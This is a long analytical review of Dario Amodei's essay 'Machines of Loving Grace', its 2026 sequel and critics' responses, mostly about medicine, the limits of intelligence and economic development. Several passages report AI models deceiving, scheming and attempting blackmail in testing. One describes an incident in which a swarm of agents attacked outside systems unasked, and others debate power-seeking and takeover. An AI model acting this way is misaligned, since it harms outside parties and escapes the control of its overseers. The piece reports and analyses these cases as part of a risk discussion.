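# Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and the responses to it

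## What the essay set out to do, and its theory of what limits intelligence

"Machines of Loving Grace", which Dario Amodei published in October 2024, is an essay of about 14,000 words on the good that very capable AI could do. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and worked in biology and neuroscience before moving into AI in 2014. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He co-founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and others after leaving OpenAI.

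*Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", in which people live free of labour under the care of benevolent computers. In the essay, Amodei tried to sketch what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty and economic development, peace and government, and work and meaning. He called the results guesses and hoped that specialists would jointly write a better version. He still went into detail because he thought a concrete picture advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

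Before the essay, Amodei had talked mostly about the dangers of AI, and he gave four reasons for that. Market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so working on the risks makes more difference. AI companies that dwell on benefits sound like propagandists. He disliked hearing technology leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. And the few people who discuss radical futures tend to bring up mind uploading and space travel, which makes everyone else take the subject less seriously. He expected to go on talking mainly about risks, but he wrote the essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they also needed something to fight for.

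Amodei's forecasts assume that the AI he describes exists and that someone has dealt with its risks. They cover the five to ten years after that AI arrives, whenever that is, and include a "compressed 21st century" in medicine. The essay makes little attempt to persuade readers who doubt either assumption.

### What counts as powerful AI

Everything therefore hangs on what starts the clock. Amodei avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, because he finds it imprecise and loaded with hype. He writes "powerful AI" and means a system, probably similar in form to today's large language models, with these properties:

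1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
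3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and go off and do it, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate the way people do.

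Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

The speed figure was the least futuristic item on the list. Amodei explains in a footnote that it roughly described the AI of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs ten minutes to write a page of 400 words, thirty times as long as the AI. The more demanding parts of the definition are the level of skill, its breadth, and the ability to work unsupervised.

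### Why more intelligence does not mean instant results

Amodei rejects two answers to the question of how fast such a country would change the world. One is the "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and solves every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run, however clever the experimenter. The opposite answer is that data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious worry, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would speed up drastically, particularly if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

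Amodei borrows an idea from economics to say something more useful than "somewhere in between". Economists ask how much output rises when a producer adds a little more of one input, such as labour or capital, and keeps the rest the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei similarly proposes asking how much faster a task gets done if those doing it are smarter, and what still limits their speed once they are very smart.

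Suppose, for example, that a project takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes a hundred times as fast, the six years shrink to about three weeks and the project takes a little over four years. Another hundredfold speedup saves only about three more weeks, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting. Believers in the Singularity in effect assume that projects involve no waiting, while sceptics assume that they are nearly all waiting.

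Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments must be run in sequence, each building on the last. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist would have much the same problem, though it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

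Intrinsic complexity is a harder barrier. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, in which three masses attract one another and their motion is generally chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows roughly as δ·e^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby paths diverge. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, at about t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ). Because of the logarithm, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the initial measurement extends the forecast by only 6.9/λ.

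Humans also impose constraints through laws, habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, even though the technology works. The last constraint is physical law. For example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. A biologist who needs live animals this year might later invent a method that gets the same answer from cells in a dish. Someone can build the missing instrument. A better-designed clinical trial system would get the same safety with less delay. So Amodei expects the limits to hold intelligence back badly at first, then less and less as it is used to find ways around all of them except physical law. In the ten-year project, intelligence first removes the time spent thinking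 and later starts to shorten the four years of waiting. Most of the disagreement about his forecasts ought to be about how soon that second stage comes in each field, which the framework alone does not settle.

Amodei's optimism that the constraints on intelligence will loosen looks weakest for human constraints. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* is friendly to his question and finds it useful for seeing where AI might change things fast. But it argues that American healthcare and defence procurement have had plenty of creative reform proposals for decades and lack the political will to act on them. It is not obvious that intelligence produces political will. Amodei does list the behaviour of governments as a constraint, but his examples of getting around it, such as helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy, still need somebody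 in power to agree.

### Footnote 10 and AI that builds AI

In footnote 10, Amodei writes that powerful AI could help create even more powerful AI, and probably will. But he expects the effect to be smaller than one might imagine, because here too the returns to intelligence diminish and other factors soon limit progress.

The strongest objection came later, in replies to the essay's 2026 sequel, which uses the same scenario of a country of geniuses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that such a country would obviously turn to improving itself. He expected it to quickly solve robotics, make computation more efficient and develop other technologies, so he thought it was mostly the wrong question to ask what a steady population of geniuses would do over several years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly complained that Amodei reasons about modest gains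 in capability and then writes as if progress more or less stopped there, and Mowshowitz endorsed this complaint.

Amodei's own list of limits gives this objection some force. AI research doesn't need lab animals or clinical trials. Its experiments run on chips, so the outside world slows it much less than it slows biology, and its main constraint is computing power. By his own test, returns to intelligence could stay high for longer in AI research than in most fields. The footnote holds up better as he used it, to estimate the speed of science outside AI, where a system ten times as clever would still wait just as long for a cell culture. Even there, good robots and cheap simulation would shorten the wait, and a system that keeps improving would presumably develop them sooner.

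A commenter under the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post suggested that AIs robustly smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than themselves, and would put it off until they knew how to control it. Another replied that this was unreasonably hopeful, because companies will probably get such a system by training it intensively to do research, so it will have a drive to do research.

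Amodei's view has changed a lot since he wrote the footnote. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he called for the industry to slow down.

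### Praise, suspicion, and the missing essay on risk

Much of the essay's welcome in 2024 had to do with its author. In *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, Losey (2024), a lawyer who writes about AI, called the essay a breath of fresh air from a man he had thought of as gloomy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been making similar predictions for years, but Losey saw Altman as a salesman and Amodei as a scientist who went into specifics. He also rejected the view of "cynics" that the essay was a pitch to raise money.

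Some commentators remained cynical in 2026. In June, The New Republic made the charge of hype in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. When Anthropic went public that November, Matthew d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with its trillion-dollar share sale.

Amodei anticipated the objection that he has an interest in promoting AI. He wrote in the essay that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is traders' slang for praising what you own. This is candid, but admitting to an interest does not remove it, and a skilled promoter might say the same thing. His warnings do not clear him either, because telling people that a product could overturn the balance of power also advertises it. Actions that disadvantage his company are better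 evidence of his sincerity than anything he writes about his motives. None of this bears on whether his forecasts are right, since someone with a financial stake can still be correct about how long a cell culture takes.

People who worry more about AI than Amodei does had a different complaint. On LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders had written a long, readable account of the benefits but nothing as thorough, for the same broad audience, about the possibility that AI could kill everyone or take control from humanity. The commenter wrote that the word "extinction" did not appear anywhere on Anthropic's website or on Amodei's. Others replied that Amodei had raised existential risk in written testimony to the US Senate in 2023 and had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Both are true, but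 the complaint was a fair description of the published record in 2024, because neither congressional testimony nor a one-sentence statement is comparable to a 14,000-word essay for general readers.

### The sequel on risks

Amodei filled the gap fifteen months later with "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. At about 20,000 words, it was longer than the essay on benefits. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings.

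In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the definition of powerful AI word for word and asks the reader to imagine advising a major state on national security. Around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions in the time anyone else takes one. The adviser might worry that the country has hostile aims of its own. Even if it only follows orders, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it trades peacefully, it could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. The speed of change might also destabilise societies in ways that nobody has planned for. Amodei thinks humanity can get through all this, and that the odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

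The argument about hostile aims is the most contested. Amodei rejects the idea that AI simply does as it is told, because models in testing have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail. He also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. The reasoning behind that claim is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to reach many goals should learn to want it. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes a machine fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. His more modest worry is that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behavior will be coherent, persistent and destructive.

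Mowshowitz thought this clearly caricatured the pessimists. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, who says a superintelligence with a hundred goals is as dangerous as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. One LessWrong reader partly sided with Amodei, arguing that a system maximising a hundred simple goals would still convert nearly everything to serve the goal whose returns diminished most slowly, so "monomaniacal" describes its behaviour well enough. But the reader thought Amodei was wrong to call this single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because pessimists had argued for it at length.

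Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how to extrapolate from current models, which are psychologically messy. Amodei reasons from that messiness, while Mowshowitz expects it to disappear as the systems outgrow their limitations, much as top human performers lose their quirks within their specialty. Experiments can't settle this, at least until models are much stronger. Mowshowitz also thought "autonomy risks" was much too polite a term for AI taking over and everyone dying. In the sequel, Amodei does write about AI exterminating humanity, so the earlier objection about the missing word is now much weaker.

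### How much of the definition AI meets in late 2026

AI now meets a good part of the definition, but unevenly. Amodei's tests of raw intelligence were proving theorems, writing software and writing novels. In January he described models as beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have since progressed well beyond that. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. It is harder to say whether AI can write great novels. The definition also requires superiority in most fields at once. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said models were starting to do doctoral-level and professional work, but were further along in code than elsewhere, and he called the frontier "a little bit uneven". In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was overtaking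 humans "in domain after domain", which still leaves some domains where it has not.

AI can now clearly work through a computer, and its skill at hacking is alarming. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had shown AI to be a tool of national strategic importance. Directing laboratory experiments better than the best scientists is much harder, and skill at hacking is not evidence that AI can do it. The criterion that the AI has no body but can run machines doesn't specify how well it must run them, so it does little to distinguish powerful AI from weaker systems.

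The evaluation group METR has a rough measure of how well models handle long unsupervised tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but that is still well short of weeks, and most of the evidence is about software.

The best demonstration of copies working together was an accident that Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He described them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale, but it is also evidence that they don't meet another part of the definition, which has the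 AI asking for clarification like a sensible employee. Amodei based the figure of millions of copies on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. AI systems had the speed the definition requires from the start.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped by a year or so, while his wording has gone from "could" to "likely". In October 2024 he gave 2026 as the earliest date, a little over a year away. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away. In June he wrote that the world is likely to get it if the scaling laws, the steady gains in ability that come from more computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz, who takes the technology very seriously, had put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10 percent in his reply to the sequel, before the acceleration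 that Amodei dates to the summer. Amodei's June estimate still placed powerful AI in the future, so his five to ten years had not yet begun.

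## Medicine and the mind: a century of progress in five to ten years

Amodei's best-known forecast is that medicine will make as much progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives as human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Many biologists would dismiss this because their experiments are slow, and studies on people can take decades. Their data are also plentiful but poor, because any measurement of a living thing mixes the effect under study with thousands of others. A common complaint is therefore that AI can improve the analysis of biologists' data but can't give them better data to work with.

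Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, rather than a tool for analysing data. It would choose the experiments and run them through laboratory robots, or tell people what to do as a professor tells graduate students. It would also invent instruments and methods that could improve the data.

Amodei estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR for editing genes, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks the rest of medicine mostly follows from them, and that they are held back mainly by a shortage of talent. The same few researchers make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects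 that nobody expected much from. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue a lot of them at once. He believes hundreds remain to be made, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

Glenn Lockwood, who annotated the essay on his website, found Amodei's point that the same people often make several major discoveries "powerfully compelling". It is decent evidence, but people who have made one great discovery also get more money and better students, which must help them make the next.

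Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that people had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but they didn't work out that these were an immune defence until the mid-2000s, partly because they first needed virus genomes for comparison. Gene editing followed in 2012. A cleverer reader of the literature might have saved several years, but probably not 25.

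The claim that medicine mostly follows from such discoveries has a bigger problem. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold, even though DNA sequencing improved a billionfold, as OpenAI notes in a document on biomedical research. Researchers call this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) spelled backwards. Something between the discovery and the pharmacy has offset the gains from better tools, and Amodei's prediction requires AI to fix that too.

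### What a tenfold speed-up requires

As an illustration, suppose that a share f of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and that AI does everything else 100 times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/100)

The speed-up is about 9 if f is 10 percent, 17 if it is 5 percent and 50 if it is 1 percent. For faster work alone to produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up, f has to be about 9 percent. In the ten-year project described earlier, four years are spent waiting, so f is 40 percent and the speed-up is only 2.5.

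Running projects in parallel does much more, and it explains an apparent inconsistency in the essay. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would require at least a century of progress per calendar year. The difference comes from the time spent waiting for results. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting a year and designed around the results of the one before. No amount of intelligence could finish them in under five years. But a thousand such projects running in parallel could all finish within ten years, while none could finish in one.

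Parallel work can't help where one discovery has to wait for another. Ten times as many projects also need roughly ten times the mice, chemicals and bench space, unless each experiment uses less. Amodei adds that AI could design experiments that yield more information per round, which would reduce the number of rounds.

### Slow cells and expensive DNA

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, replied to the essay in November 2024 with *Levers for Biological Progress*, which details how long laboratory work takes and how much it costs. Copying a piece of DNA and getting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Amodei says genome sequencing and synthesis have both become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, but the cost of sequencing has fallen much further. Reading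 a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, while the price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter to 10 cents and stopped falling around 2020. A computer can design a protein of 1,000 amino acids, but testing it requires buying a gene 3,000 letters long for hundreds of dollars.

McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing, and the cause was a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket. To find it, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't have been there. A virtual biologist directing experiments through a screen would have missed the film unless somebody had thought to point a camera at the dish.

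Biologists would like to replace many experiments with a "virtual cell", a sufficiently accurate computer simulation. McCarty wants one too but thinks the data needed to build it don't exist. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the others seemed entirely normal.

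Design has progressed since then. Patrick Collison reported in *Arc Discoveries* that scientists at the Arc Institute used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built the viruses, which killed *E. coli* very effectively. So a model can design something that works without anyone fully understanding the cell, at least for viruses, which are among the simplest things with genomes.

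McCarty and Amodei largely agree on which tools matter but disagree about the order. McCarty wants faster experiments and better measurements first, so that AI has data to learn from, whereas Amodei expects AI to invent them. Amodei is probably right in the long run, since few of McCarty's obstacles are laws of nature. For instance, *E. coli* needs 20 minutes to divide, but a salt-marsh bacterium divides in under ten. However, a forecast of five to ten years depends heavily on the first two or three years, and McCarty's account of those is more convincing.

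### Wolf's objection and the mathematics of 2026

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has more doubts about whether AI systems will be geniuses than about whether laboratories can keep up with them. In *The Einstein AI model*, published in early 2025, he agreed that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but he thought current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He struggled because he was good at answering questions but bad at challenging what he had learned, and he thinks AI companies are training the same kind of student. His counterexample is Copernicus, who, as he puts it, went against his entire training data. That June, he made a similar comparison to Fortune (2025), saying that inventing the game of Go is a bigger feat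 than mastering it.

Wolf also uses CRISPR, as an example of someone asking a question nobody had thought to ask. Amodei sees it as a connection between known facts, which a system that has read everything ought to be good at making. Amodei's reading seems more accurate, because biologists already had clumsier ways of editing genes and badly wanted a better one, so the question had largely been asked.

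Part of Wolf's case was that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That is now out of date. In 2026 AI produced many new results in mathematics, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

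Wolf had partly anticipated this. He predicted that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than the best human ones, but said this would not count as a paradigm shift. That would require opening a new area of mathematics by linking fields that nobody had connected. Counting solved open problems can't show whether AI does this, because people had already posed every problem on the list.

People have already asked many of medicine's questions, however, such as how to prevent Alzheimer's. Wolf's objection matters most where answering a question means giving up a favourite assumption. For example, if the usual account of how the protein beta-amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's is badly wrong, a yes-man AI will keep designing drugs that fit it.

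Mathematics is also close to the easiest possible test of Amodei's theory. A proof needs no laboratory, so f is close to zero. A computer can often find a mistake in a proof within minutes, while a wrong idea about a disease may go undetected until a trial fails years later. The results of 2026 are good evidence that AI can supply the intelligence, but almost no evidence of how long biologists will have to wait for their experiments.

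### Cancer, ageing and the rest of the list

Amodei admits that no rigorous method lies behind his list of what a compressed century would bring. It includes:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, with drug-resistant hospital strains as a possible exception
- a fall of 95 percent or more in both cancer deaths and new cases of cancer
- prevention of most genetic disease by screening embryos, and cures for most people who already have one
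- prevention of Alzheimer's, though perhaps no repair of existing damage
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, so Amodei thinks human science would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. Compounded, that pace would cut death rates by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent cut would take about 148 years. The shortfall isn't enormous, since a decline of 3 percent a year would reach 95 percent within a century. A more serious weakness is that much of the past decline came from people smoking less and doctors finding tumours earlier, and AI can't speed those up the way it speeds up research. His forecast also covers new cases, which a trend in deaths doesn't support.

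The forecast for lifespan rests on a looser analogy. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". But life expectancy can rise without anyone ageing more slowly. If half of a population died at 5 and the other half at 75, the average would be 40, and saving every child would raise it to 75. Reaching 150 requires slowing ageing itself, as Amodei concedes. He is still willing to trust the smooth trend, and points out that some turtles live 200 years and that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, though even 50 percent is well short of doubling.

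### Clinical trials

Most delay in medicine comes after the discovery, when companies test drugs on people. Amodei blames some of this delay on bureaucracy, but much of it on testing drugs that barely work. By a standard rule of thumb, each arm of a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the natural spread in outcomes. That is 64 patients per arm if d is 0.5, and 1,600 if d is 0.1. Powerful AI should find drugs with larger effects, and regulators approve those faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

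He is right about the statistics, but trials are large for other reasons too, such as the need to detect rare harms. Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, works so well that a few dozen patients could have shown it. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Yet Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not decide until mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is about seven years after chemists identified the compound. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

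Treatments for diseases that develop slowly are harder still to test. COVID vaccine trials finished quickly because unvaccinated volunteers kept catching the virus, but McCarty notes that Alzheimer's unfolds over decades. If people who would otherwise fall ill at 75 had to start taking a perfect preventive drug at 55, it would take 20 years to show from symptoms that the drug works. Researchers can save time by testing people who are already close to falling ill, if the drug still works that late, or by tracking a biological marker instead of the disease. Amodei thinks a trustworthy marker is probably the most important thing missing from research on ageing. But it takes at least one long trial to show that changing a marker also changes the disease. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year window and not know it yet.

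Alzheimer's research also still produces drugs with the kind of ambiguous results Amodei complains about. The Biotech Times' *AriBio's AR1001 hits Phase 3 endpoint in Alzheimer's monotherapy* (2026) reported in November that patients taking no other treatment declined 31 percent more slowly in a late-stage trial of AR1001, but the result for the wider group was not statistically significant.

### The mind

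Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain and expects progress along four routes. AI can help chemists and geneticists find drugs, as in the rest of medicine. It can improve the tools that record and alter the activity of individual neurons. Neuroscientists can use theories from AI research about how networks learn. AI can also improve therapy, perhaps through an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps them improve.

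The third and most original route is to apply what has been learned from AI to the brain. Researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside trained AI systems, can experiment on artificial neurons far more easily than anyone can on real ones, because reaching real neurons often means cutting into an animal's brain. Real neurons work differently in many ways, but Amodei suspects that these differences won't matter for most of the interesting questions. He notes that a mechanism first found in AI systems later turned up in the brains of mice. He also thinks neuroscientists should pay more attention to what a brain is trained to do, because in AI, a simple goal and a lot of data have produced very complex behaviour.

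Amodei guesses that most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, can be cured. Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities may be harder to cure because they seem to involve the structure of the brain. He also expects people to get help with everyday troubles such as a quick temper or poor focus, and to have more frequent moments of joy and inspiration. He leaves out uploading minds to computers, which he considers possible in principle but unlikely within ten years.

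These are the least well supported of his medical forecasts. He assumes that people would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years without AI, but cites no trend comparable to the fall in cancer death rates. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease and spent his time in neuroscience building probes. Basic knowledge of the brain is also limited. Scientists published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain in 2024, but according to McCarty, the Wellcome Trust had estimated that a mouse's would take 17 years and $10 billion. The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to do it for under $100 million, and Amodei's argument depends on savings of that size. He also proposes screening embryos for the risk of mental illness, but this can't show results within his five-to-ten-year window, because a child born in 2032 wouldn't reach the usual age of onset for schizophrenia until around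 2050.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest. Its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and their head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for it.

Rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung-scarring disease, has a better claim, because AI picked both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Its developers reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they got from choosing the target to a drug candidate in about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, so AI saved perhaps two or three years. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity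 rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is promising, but the trial was small and short. The final trial, with about 320 patients, began in September 2026, and its organisers expect the main results in October 2029, so it alone should take about as long as AI saved.

Even if AI doesn't shorten clinical trials, it could still do a lot for medicine by supplying better drugs to test. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs get through the first phase of human trials, 33 percent through the second and 25 to 30 percent through the third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6 or 7 percent get through all three. If every drug worked, the same trials would yield about 15 times as many medicines. Improving the drugs that enter trials is probably the best route to Amodei's tenfold speedup, and he points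 to it when he hopes for cell and animal models that better predict what will happen in people.

The early evidence is mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reported that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in the first phase of clinical trials, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage might not last. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the Alphabet-backed company that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind founded, raised $5 billion in November but still has no drug in human trials.

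In September 2026 Amodei made a bolder prediction, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If powerful AI arrives around 2027 or 2028, as he now expects, it would have roughly three to nine years to do this. If it had only three years, most of the cures would have to be in trials already. He made the prediction while calling for a slowdown that might delay the most capable AI by a year or two. He knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

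The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, on the website AI Progress Tracker, gives the essay's 18 predictions an average score of 18 percent, with Alzheimer's at 15 and lifespan at 10. The site describes its scores as judgment, not measurement, and an AI model updates them by checking each week's news against rules set by the site's maker. A low score is also little evidence against forecasts whose time period has not begun. In its latest change, on 30 November, the tracker cut infectious disease by two points, to 31, because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. Amodei argues that new medicines, unlike nuclear power, generally get used once they exist, but these countries lost that status even though a measles vaccine has existed since 1963.

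## Poverty, work and meaning in an economy run largely by AI

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure diseases. Two of the limits he lists, intrinsic complexity and human constraints, are especially strong in economies. Corruption also deepens poverty in many poor countries, and poverty leads to more corruption. Amodei put annual income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones.

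He also doubts that AI could plan an economy. Economists have long debated whether a central planner could ever know enough to do the job of market prices, a question known as the "socialist calculation problem". Amodei suspects an economy resembles a chaotic system, so people have to manage it mostly from the bottom up. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies like Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei still thinks governments shouldn't turn their economic policy over to an AI, even a capable one.

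In *AI #86*, his October 2024 reply to the essay, Mowshowitz thought nobody would need to solve the calculation problem. He expected powerful AI to create so much wealth that people would go without only if others chose not to share. That may be right in the long run, but Amodei's targets are for the first five to ten years.

### Getting medicine to the poorest countries

Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries in that time. He would like the developing world to end up healthier than rich countries are today. Vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, and he notes that polio and guinea worm are each down to fewer than 100 cases a year. AI could plan such campaigns better, and new biology could make them simpler. For example, people need treatment every time they catch malaria, so a one-dose vaccine would save a lot of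 work. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease would save even more, because it takes a few centrally run releases instead of millions of individual treatments.

Past disease campaigns are less encouraging about speed. The final smallpox campaign took about ten years, from 1967 to 1977, with a vaccine that dated from the 18th century. The polio campaign began in 1988, aimed to finish by 2000, and is still going. Amodei's ten years also have to include inventing and testing the new medicines. If a drug passes its trials in year seven, health workers have three years to deliver it. Half seems plausible for vaccines and mosquito control, but very optimistic for anything that requires a hospital.

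### The opt-out problem

Some people will refuse what AI offers, as some refuse vaccines now. Amodei worries that those "least able to make good decisions" will reject the technologies that would help them decide better. They would then fall further behind and might become a "dystopian underclass". He doesn't think it is ethical to coerce them and would rather improve people's understanding of science. He expects the problem to fade, because most people who complain about a technology eventually adopt it if the choice is theirs.

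Benjamin Riley titled his October 2024 critique of the essay "Techno-optimism as digital eugenics". Eugenicists ranked people by their supposed mental quality, and governments that followed them sterilised people by force. Amodei explicitly rejects force, so the word "eugenics" is unfair to him in that respect. But he sorts people by how well they make decisions, and his example assumes that the worst decision-makers are the ones who refuse new technology. Someone might understand a mood-improving drug and still not want it. His proposal to screen embryos for mental illness, which he expects to be controversial, is the part of the essay closest to the original meaning of eugenics, even if parents choose it freely.

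Mowshowitz was comfortable with individuals opting out because he thought the loss would be their own. But unvaccinated people can pass infectious diseases to others, and nobody can opt out of released mosquitoes. Amodei's opposition to coercion is much harder to uphold when a village objects to a mosquito release than when a patient declines a pill. He doesn't discuss who would have to agree to a release.

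### Can poor countries grow by 20 percent a year?

Amodei's "dream scenario" is 20 percent annual economic growth in the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had accelerated. He says this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years, and much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level. He stresses that it will not happen by default.

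The table starts from $2,000 per person and shows the effect of different growth rates, with and without Africa's 2.5 percent annual population growth.

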